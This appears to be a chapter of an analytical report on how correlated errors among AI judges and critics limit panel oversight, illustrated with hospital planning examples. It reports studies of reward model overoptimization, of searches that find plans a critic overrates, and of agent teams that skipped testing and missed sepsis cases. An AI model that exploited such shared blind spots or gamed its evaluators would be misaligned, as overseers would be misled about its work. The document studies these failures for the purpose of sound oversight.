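### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for consulting many judges is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of voters grows. For example, if nine independent critics are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time.

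According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never influence one another still tend to be right or wrong together if they share evidence, concepts or methods, so their votes are not independent.

One attempted repair assumes only that the critics are independent given the evidence they share. The theorem then holds only if each critic is right more often than not whatever that evidence is, and some evidence misleads nearly everyone. Suppose the published record on a kind of plan is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each critic is right 80% of the time when the record is sound and 20% of the time when it misleads, or 68% overall. A majority of nine is right 79% of the time, compared with 87% if the critics were fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit as "the group cannot beat the facts".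 No panel of such critics, however large, can exceed 80%, because when the record misleads, adding critics makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Weak members can also make a panel worse, even if their errors are independent. If one critic is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the trust should use the best critic alone.

### The effective number of critics

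When critics give scores, the trust can average them. Suppose each of k critics makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two critics on the same plan have correlation ρ. (Earlier, ρ compared one critic's errors on two plans.) The variance of the summed errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

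For independent critics, it would be σ² divided by their number. The panel's average is therefore as precise as the average of

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent critics. This is the effective number of critics. As k grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.39. With ρ = 0.39, nine critics have an effective number of 9/4.12, or 2.2, and adding more such critics can't raise it above 2.6. With ρ = 0.9, twelve critics have an effective number of only 1.1.

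The table applies this to the earlier example of choosing among 16 plans. It gives the average effect of the top-ranked plan in standard deviations above the average plan. The two right-hand columns are for critics whose individual scores correlate with the real effects at 0.36 and 0.70.

| Panel | Effective number | Effect of chosen plan, weaker critics | Effect of chosen plan, stronger critics |
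|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| Twelve, ρ = 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| Nine, ρ = 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.39 | 2.56 | 0.93 | 1.49 |
| Nine, independent | 9 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Nine critics whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.39 are still clearly better than one, but one strong critic is better than any number of weak ones with errors this correlated.

### Why a panel can be confident and wrong

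Arbuzov divides critics' errors into noise, individual bias and common error. Noise would change if the same critic read the same plan again. Individual bias persists across readings, but other critics don't share it. Common error also persists, and it affects every critic on the panel.

Asking one critic to judge a plan several times reduces only the noise in its judgments. Arbuzov cites a study of 428 people in which averaging two guesses by the same person was as good as averaging guesses from 1.11 different people, or 1.32 if the second guess came three weeks later. Consulting different critics also averages out their individual biases, but not the errors they share.

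Suppose an expert team would shorten the waiting list by 2 percentage points, and every critic overestimates this by 3 points because of the same optimistic reports. Each critic's own bias has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise in each forecast has a standard deviation of 2. One critic's forecast averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a forecast of 5 has a 95% range of about 0.6 to 9.4, which includes the true value of 2. Averaging nine critics reduces the standard deviation to 0.75 but leaves the shared 3-point error unchanged. If the average is also 5, the 95% range calculated from the critics' spread is 3.5 to 6.5, which excludes the true value.

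If such an overestimate is the same for every plan, it cannot be detected from the effective number, because ρ measures only how errors vary from plan to plan.

Shared error also limits how far a panel can reduce the optimizer's curse. In an example from Arbuzov, judges whose scores reflect noise and lasting preferences rate 20 equally good candidates. A single judge overstates the winner's value by 2.09 units on average. Averaging ten judges' scores reduces this to 0.66 if their preferences are uncorrelated, but only to 1.07 if their preferences have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, adding more judges cannot bring the overstatement below 0.89.

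Comparing two plans in both orders cancels critics' shared bias toward whichever plan comes first, but not a shared bias toward longer plans, because the longer plan is the same one in either order.

### When both critics accept a bad plan

A trust might instead give each critic a veto, so that a bad plan goes ahead only if all of them accept it. Suppose the first critic accepts a share p₁ of bad plans, the second accepts a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both accept a bad plan is the product p₁p₂ plus the covariance of their errors. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and an error that either happens or doesn't has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). So

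P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each critic accepts 10% of bad plans and their errors are independent, both accept the same bad plan 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, that rises to 4.6% (1% + 0.4 × 9%). The second critic then catches 54% of the bad plans the first one accepts, instead of 90%.

The trust can also use the formula to decide whether to look for a second critic that is more accurate or one that differs more from the first. In the table, the two critics start with equal error rates and ρ = 0.4.

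| Change to the second critic | Both accept, if each starts at 10% | Both accept, if each starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Half the error rate | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| Half the correlation | 2.8% | 13.2% |

Halving the correlation halves the formula's second term and leaves the first unchanged. Halving the second critic's error rate halves the first term and cuts the second by about a quarter. Halving the error rate therefore helps more when the first term is larger than about half the second, which happens when critics make many mistakes or their errors are weakly correlated. With ρ = 0.4, the two changes help equally when each critic initially accepts about 16% of bad plans.

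Accuracy also guarantees a limit on joint errors, even when nobody knows how correlated the critics' errors are. Two critics can't both accept bad plans more often than the more accurate one does alone. If the second critic accepts 2% of bad plans, the two jointly accept at most 2%, even if the first critic shares all its mistakes.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to explain why pairing models from different families may help little. In one comparison, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

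When a panel averages its critics' scores, having critics who make different errors matters more as the panel grows. According to Arbuzov's summary, the researchers P. J. Lamberson and Scott Page found that the most accurate type of forecaster should form the majority of a small group, but the type whose errors vary together least should form the majority of a large one. Suppose type A critics each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, while type B critics have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. With three critics, the error in the averaged score has a lower variance for type A than for type B (0.73 against 0.80). With four, type B is better (0.65 against 0.70), and its advantage grows as more critics are added.

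Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the critics on a panel of more than two will miss the same flaw. If three critics each accept 10% of bad plans and every pair has zero correlation, the share of bad plans that all three accept could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. It would be 0.1% if the critics were fully independent.

### What the critics' scores cannot reveal

A trust cannot detect errors its critics share by studying their scores alone, for instance by checking whether the critics disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that detecting them requires further assumptions or outside information.

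Suppose two critics give the expert-team plan 6 and 5, and the referral scheme 3 and 4. The true values could be 5.5 and 3.5, which would make the panel's averages right. They could also be 3.5 and 5.5, with the critics on average overrating the expert-team plan by 2 and underrating the referral scheme by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can show which plan is better. The general proof works the same way. For each plan, it adds some amount to the true quality and subtracts the same amount from every critic's error, which leaves every score and every disagreement unchanged.

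A panel whose critics disagree less can even have a larger error. Suppose nine critics score plans on a common scale, and each critic's errors have a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, their scores differ from the panel average by a mean square of 0.89, and the panel average has an error variance of 0.11. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the mean square difference falls to 0.09 and the error variance of the average rises to 0.91. The independent panel is far more accurate, although its critics disagree ten times as much. A trust that asked people to check only the plans its critics disagreed about would miss the mistakes that all the critics made.

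To find common error, the trust needs an external anchor, a measure of quality that doesn't come from the panel, such as the measured effect of a completed plan. But measurements are noisy too. If bad luck makes a plan's measured effect 2 points too low, every critic looks 2 points more optimistic than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single anchor looks exactly like common error among the critics.

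A second anchor can remove this illusion if its errors are independent of the first anchor's and of the critics'. For each plan, the trust calculates the panel's error against each anchor, removes any constant offset, and multiplies the two results. Averaging these products over many plans cancels the anchors' noise and leaves the variance of the panel's error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, using one very noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.63, and using two gave 0.62.

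Using other language models as anchors is risky. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models (models trained to score answers) from different families. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one model was a poor measure of quality there.

An anchor may also share the critics' mistakes, as experienced managers would if they had read the same optimistic reports. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, derived a way to estimate how much each anchor shares them, using at least two critics and two anchors. The method assumes that all the shared error comes from a single source. It can't detect an error that affects every critic and every anchor equally, because it counts that error as real quality. A bias that all the critics pick up from a shared prompt can also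 make an anchor that shares their mistakes look independent. Sunkavalli tested the single-source assumption on a panel of human raters and a panel of models from six providers. It failed on both, so the method hasn't yet produced a valid estimate for a real panel.

Cases with known answers avoid most of these problems. Arbuzov suggests having each critic score such cases several times. The variation between repeats shows the critic's noise, comparing its scores with the known answers shows its bias, and comparing critics case by case shows which errors they share. These tests are easy to run on planning puzzles, but critics that err independently on puzzles may still share errors when judging plans for hospitals.

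### Guarantees for a limited search

Common error does more damage when a program drafts many plans and the trust picks the one with the highest average score. Some drafts will happen to appeal to a mistake that all the critics make. Afrin and Shihab calculated how bad this can get with K candidates. If v limits how widely the panel's average error varies, then

expected overstatement of the chosen plan ≤ b + √(2v ln K),

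expected regret ≤ 2√(2v ln K),

where b is the panel's average error on all plans of this kind. It affects the overstatement but not the choice, so it doesn't appear in the second formula. The regret formula follows from the fact that the chosen plan scored at least as high as the best one. Any shortfall in its real value must therefore come from the difference between the panel's errors on the two plans, which can't exceed the gap between its largest and smallest errors.

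For nine critics whose errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and ρ = 0.39, v is 0.46. With 16 plans, expected regret is at most 3.19 times the standard deviation of one critic's errors, compared with 1.57 times if the critics were independent. With 1,000 plans, the limit for the correlated critics is 5.03 times, so it rises slowly as plans are added.

The limits are cautious. In simulations with normally distributed errors, average regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. They also depend on several assumptions:

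- Apart from the constant b, the panel's errors must average zero over the kind of plans the program drafts.
- Extreme errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. A measured variance or correlation can't establish this.
- The number of candidates must be finite. The program may use earlier scores to decide what to draft next, but the first two conditions must still hold for each new draft, given everything that came before.

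Repeatedly training the program against the critics can steer it towards plans they misjudge, which would break the last condition. The trust also can't calculate v from the critics' scores, because v includes the error they share.

Afrin and Shihab therefore derived a version that estimates the variance with two anchors and replaces the second assumption with a known limit on the size of the errors. They tested it on school maths problems, where they could check the answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimate was so uncertain that the guarantee ruled out nothing. They calculated that a useful estimate would need about 100,000 pairs, far more measured plans than any hospital group will have.

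Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 questions of the same kind. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the questions, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model managed. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the other ways of combining the scores picked correct answers clearly more often than a simple average.

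### Catching contradictions without knowing the answer

Without an anchor, the trust can prove that critics share some errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "the expert team will shorten the list by at least 2 points" and "the expert team will not shorten the list by at least 2 points". The trust asks each critic about the two claims separately. A critic that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and if two critics each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the trust doesn't know which one it is.

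The share of pairs in which both critics accept both claims is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. In an example from the paper, two critics judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The trust can identify these six without knowing which claims are true, so it knows the rate of shared error is at least 6%, though the actual rate is 10%.

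The bound misses every case in which at least one critic accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That critic's answers are consistent, so the trust can't distinguish them from correct answers without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues proved that verdicts alone can't give a higher bound without extra assumptions. They also tested the bound on models' yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. It revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted, depending on the dataset.

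The errors the bound misses are probably the ones that matter most for choosing plans. If all the critics learned a bias towards new buildings, they will accept the claim that a surgical centre would do more than a referral scheme and reject the opposite claim. The bound could then be zero even though every critic made the same mistake. Training critics to be more consistent lowers the bound even if they share just as many errors. The bound also fails if both claims in a pair can be true.

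Models' internal activations may reveal some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues used claims with known answers to train a detector on the activations of pairs of models. The detector was meant to find false claims among those that both models' activations indicated were true. On familiar datasets, it rated a random false claim as more likely to be false than a random true one 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

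## How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence about shared error comes from multiple-choice tests, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions. Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, since two accurate models agree mostly because both are right. Two large studies from 2025 corrected for this in different ways, and both found that better models make more similar mistakes.

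Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models' agreement with what independent errors would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

On questions with ten options, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently choose the same option 81% of the time. If they choose the same option 90.5% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 90.5% is halfway between 81% and 100%. The full measure uses the probability a model gives each option, so it doesn't treat two nearly undecided models as opposites. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

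The other study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard of 71 models where each question has three wrong options, pairs picked the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

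Kim's team also estimated which traits make two models agree more often. On Helm, their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on Helm but 7 on the second leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture adds 8.

Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the rise in shared errors as models become more accurate. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions on a four-option test, and two models otherwise err independently. If each model is actually right 60% of the time, they will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, this rises to 73%, because most of their remaining "errors" are correct answers that the key marks wrong. Tempting wrong answers also raise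 agreement above the 33% expected by chance, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Shared errors also affect how a critic grades another model's work. Goel's team had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A critic that shares a false belief with the model that drafted a plan will probably miss errors based on that belief.

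### Nine judges and 51 shared mistakes

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counts as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the effective number of 2.18 used in the previous section's examples.

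All nine judges got the same 51 of the 1,000 items wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. They were unanimous on 319 items, so their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% for independent judges. A trust that skipped human review whenever nine such critics agreed would accept one wrong verdict in every eleven unanimous ones.

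The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on 94%. On the other two datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a trust would need cases with known answers to identify the best judge.

Kohli tried weighting judges' votes by their accuracy and, separately, inferring the judges' reliability from the pattern of votes, but across four datasets these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A method that also used the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Adding judges doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same three datasets and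 got an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2.

People's mistakes overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimated that ten human raters are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But this comparison favours people because the majority human view is correct by definition, so a mistake that most people make counts as a correct answer.

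### Why another model family helps so little

Taking the second critic from another developer may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families and found that pairing models across families lowered error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely reduced how often both models accepted a false claim. Their main comparison relied on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations.

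This is because diversity reduces only the joint acceptance that correlated errors add, not the amount expected from independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues separated these two amounts for the three families with more than one model, so that the same models appeared in both same-family and cross-family pairs.

| Pairs | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | Both accept a false claim |
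|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families removed about a fifth of the shared mistakes that correlation added, while the rate expected from independent errors rose slightly. With another kind of probe, these two changes cancelled out, and the total rate of shared mistakes stayed at 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a trust picks matters far more than whether they share a family.

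Greater accuracy reduced joint acceptance more. Reading verdicts from the models' activations instead of their written answers lowered it from 13.3% to 9.1%, even though the errors were no less correlated. Nearly all of the drop was in the rate of joint acceptance expected if the models' errors were independent.

Choosing the second critic from a different model family would help more if both critics were accurate. If each accepted only 3% of bad plans, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share of bad plans that both accept from 1.14% to 0.85%, or by about a quarter.

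The size of the family effect also varies between studies. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. One likely reason is that some judges in a family differed mainly in their prompts. That panel had an effective number of about 2.6 and still outperformed each of its members.

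### When forecasters share the luck of the outcome

The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models work as a single oracle with some noise.

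A correlation of 0.77 can't establish this by itself, because the forecasters' errors all include the same randomness in the outcome. Suppose every event has a 50% probability, and two forecasters each report 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's noise has a variance of 0.01, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, even though their misjudgments are independent. Two perfect forecasters would both report 50%, and their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1.

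Spiro also cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but people's errors would correlate more strongly than that on yes-or-no questions like these. If two people each had a Brier score of 0.16, and half of it came from chance in the outcomes, their errors would correlate at about 0.5 even if their misjudgments were unrelated.

Spiro's own figures allow a rough correction. Let q be the best probability anyone could have given with the available information. A model's error is then its misjudgment (p − q) minus the luck of the outcome (o − q). Luck adds the same amount, v, to the variance of each model's errors and to the covariance between two models. Removing it gives

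correlation of misjudgments = (C − v)/(V − v),

where V is the variance of one model's errors and C is the covariance. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that V is about 0.162 and C about 0.125. The human community on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084, which includes the community's own misjudgments, so v is probably no higher than that. The misjudgments would then correlate at between 0.53 (if v is 0.084) and 0.77 (if v is zero). Removing questions whose answers the models may have memorised raises the lower figure slightly.

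The models therefore seem to share a good deal of misjudgment. Some of what looks like misjudgment may just be missing information, because the models answered from memory while the human forecasters could read the news. Either problem would lead a panel of critics to make the same mistakes, but letting them search can fix only the missing information.

A cleaner measure would correlate p − q directly on questions where researchers know q. They can get q from simulated worlds that can be replayed many times, like those in *ForecastBench-Sim*. If they used market prices as q instead, errors in the prices would look like errors the models share. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), for example, found that prices on the prediction market Polymarket overestimated Russian territorial gains by 3.5 percentage points. For treatment effects, researchers can estimate the chance variation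 from the trial's size and subtract it as v in the formula above.

Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem. In Fermi problems, people estimate quantities they can't look up, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open models and measured the errors in powers of ten. They averaged each model's errors on each problem and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between models, using methods that limit the influence of extreme problems.

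These answers don't depend on luck, so this is the best evidence here that different models share misjudgments. Errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, but removing the 5.5% of problems with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%. The models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning modes switched off.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training text is the most obvious cause, since developers all train on much of the public internet. Spiro found some indirect support for this. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters had overestimated and underestimated much the same categories of question as the models later did (correlation 0.87). The models may have learned these biases from people's writing, but with only five categories the correlation could be due to chance. Kim's team found similarity between models with the same architecture,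 but such models often share training data too, so this finding can't separate the effects of architecture and data. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train otherwise identical models on different text.

Post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and give answers that people like, may also make them more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. But the effect of post-training varies. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. For 14 of them, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average.

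A model that gives success a 60% chance and failure 50% has overrated both, so what the paper calls optimism is better described as a tendency to overrate whatever event the question mentions. Spiro's three models may have had the same tendency, since they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. When Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training, the sum of the probabilities for success and failure fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. Post-training can evidently weaken the tendency in one model family and strengthen it in another.

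Judges may make the same mistakes simply because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by simulating independent judges whose accuracy depended on how much people disagreed about each item. Shared difficulty explained 7% of the gap between real and independent panels on the main dataset, or 14% with a finer division of items. But this test could miss items that people find easy and every model finds hard. The judges also seem to share a tendency to see contradictions where there are none, which accounted for about half of the mistakes on the items that all nine missed.

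A model that works quite differently can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

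Some of these mistakes may have occurred because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models, rather than because the models misunderstood. On six of the seven sets that used rating scales, Jev and every language-model judge gave lower ratings than people did. A hospital could correct that kind of error by stating its standards, but this would not correct an error learned from optimistic press releases.

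### Mixing models, adding information and debating

Choosing critics by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand, but the gains are modest. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The method needs items with known answers, which are scarce for hospital plans.

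On the Fermi problems, teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of each one. But none of 4,928 mixtures reliably beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily make their errors less alike. When Kohli's judges did this, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

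Giving critics different information is more promising, at least in principle, because it could fill a gap that every model has. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest looking up reference values for each problem but didn't test this. But giving all the critics the same sources could create a new shared error. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, English-language news about the war in Ukraine moved models' forecasts towards its framing and made them less accurate. A trust might instead give one critic the published evaluations, another the hospital's own records and a third the staff's objections, though none of these studies tried this.

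Debate mostly makes the critics agree. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own twice. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error that all the copies shared fell by only 0.9%. Revising without seeing the other answers improved accuracy at least as much. A panel that has debated will therefore look far more certain, even though it is almost exactly as wrong as before. This result applies to copies of one model. A software fault showed some agents the wrong numbers, and the researchers drew no conclusion about debate between different models.

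Apart from any shared beliefs, agents that work together can also fail because each leaves the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With two less capable models, the differences were 1 and 5 points.

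Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on this task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification.

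The task's safety and cost targets could not both be met, so some of the gap may reflect a different compromise rather than carelessness. The agents were also building something rather than judging plans. Still, a panel in which one critic checks the budget, another the staffing and a third the law could have the same weakness, because no critic is responsible for checking whether the plan works.

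In a further test, Srinivasan's teams wrote consulting proposals, which resemble plans. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, and an independent ethics lead corrected this. But another Claude model scored the proposals, so the results would not show any blind spot it shared with the writers.

Adding a person to a panel of models may help more than adding another model, even if the person is less accurate. Suppose nine models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.39. Their average has an error variance of 0.46, and adding more such models could never bring it below 0.39. Adding one person with an error variance of 2, whose errors are independent of the models', lowers it to 0.37 if the person's estimate gets about a fifth of the weight. The benefit depends on that independence, and people who have read the same press releases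 as the models, or who ask a chatbot first, will share some of the models' errors. Spiro found no clear sign that Metaculus forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, but the test could easily have missed a small shift.

### Shared errors in rankings of plans

None of these studies had several critics rank rival plans and then compared the rankings with the plans' measured effects. The study of classroom ratings compared 16 models' ratings with real results, but the models rated single teaching practices. Kim's team came closest to a ranking task by having 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. When error was measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy correlated at about 0.65. As with forecasts, any mistake in the human ratings is added to every model's measured error, so the models' own misjudgments may be less correlated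 than this figure suggests.

The researchers then simulated firms that hired according to these ratings. Firms that each used a recent model from a different company hired more of the best-rated candidates than firms that picked models at random. The recent models' errors were more alike, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed that.

Correlations measured on separate questions could greatly overstate or understate how similar two critics' errors are when they rank plans. Suppose three-quarters of each critic's error variance comes from misjudging the hospital, for instance by expecting too mild a winter. This affects all of a critic's plan scores equally, so only the remaining errors, which are specific to each plan, affect the ranking. If two critics misjudge the hospital identically and their plan-specific errors correlate at only 0.2, their overall errors correlate at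 0.8, but a second critic is still very useful. If they instead misjudge the hospital independently but share a preference for new buildings that makes their plan-specific errors correlate at 0.9, their overall errors correlate at only 0.23, but the second critic will almost always rank the plans as the first does.

Researchers could measure how strongly critics' errors are correlated by comparing their errors on the difference between two plans for the same place. Bansal's study already provides some suitable data, because its five models forecast the results of the same 269 machine-learning ideas, with many rival ideas for each contest. But the study ran each idea only once, so a lucky or unlucky run would shift all five models' errors in the same direction. Researchers would first have to repeat some of the runs to estimate how much of the apparent agreement comes from this shared luck.

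## Plans selected or trained to satisfy the critic

A test on ordinary plans doesn't show how well a critic will do once a program searches for plans the critic scores highly. In the normal-distribution model used so far, a longer search never makes the chosen plan worse on average, despite the optimizer's curse. But it can if the critic greatly overrates a few plans.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 shortens the waiting list by making referrals nearly impossible to get, and the critic misses the harm. It scores such a draft 5 standard deviations above average, but the draft's real effect is 3 below average. Among all other drafts, scores and real effects correlate at 0.70.

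| Drafts | Chance that a harmful plan wins | Average real effect of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.06 |

A test on 200 drafts would have an 82% chance of containing no harmful plans. Even in a very large test, harmful plans would lower the correlation only from 0.70 to about 0.67. Training a planner on the critic's scores has an effect similar to searching longer, because it makes high-scoring plans more common, including the harmful ones.

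One precaution is to train the critic on bad plans too. Ko and colleagues kept failed runs in MLE-World's training data because a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where accuracy matters most during a search.

### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models, which developers train on people's choices between answers and then use to train chatbots. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked those answers with the gold model.

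At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would originally have written. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fit the gold score's gain:

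best of n answers: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the peak came at 32 answers, the gain would return to zero at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

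More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early. Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, so the smaller model must make some errors of another kind, such as badly overrating certain answers.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't prevent overoptimization either.

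Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K).

For reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gain each could deliver closely followed √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons (R² of 0.95 to 0.99). The formula implies that increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also implies that the number of drafts worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, though only comparisons relevant to the case at hand count.

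### Feedback after a simulated consequence

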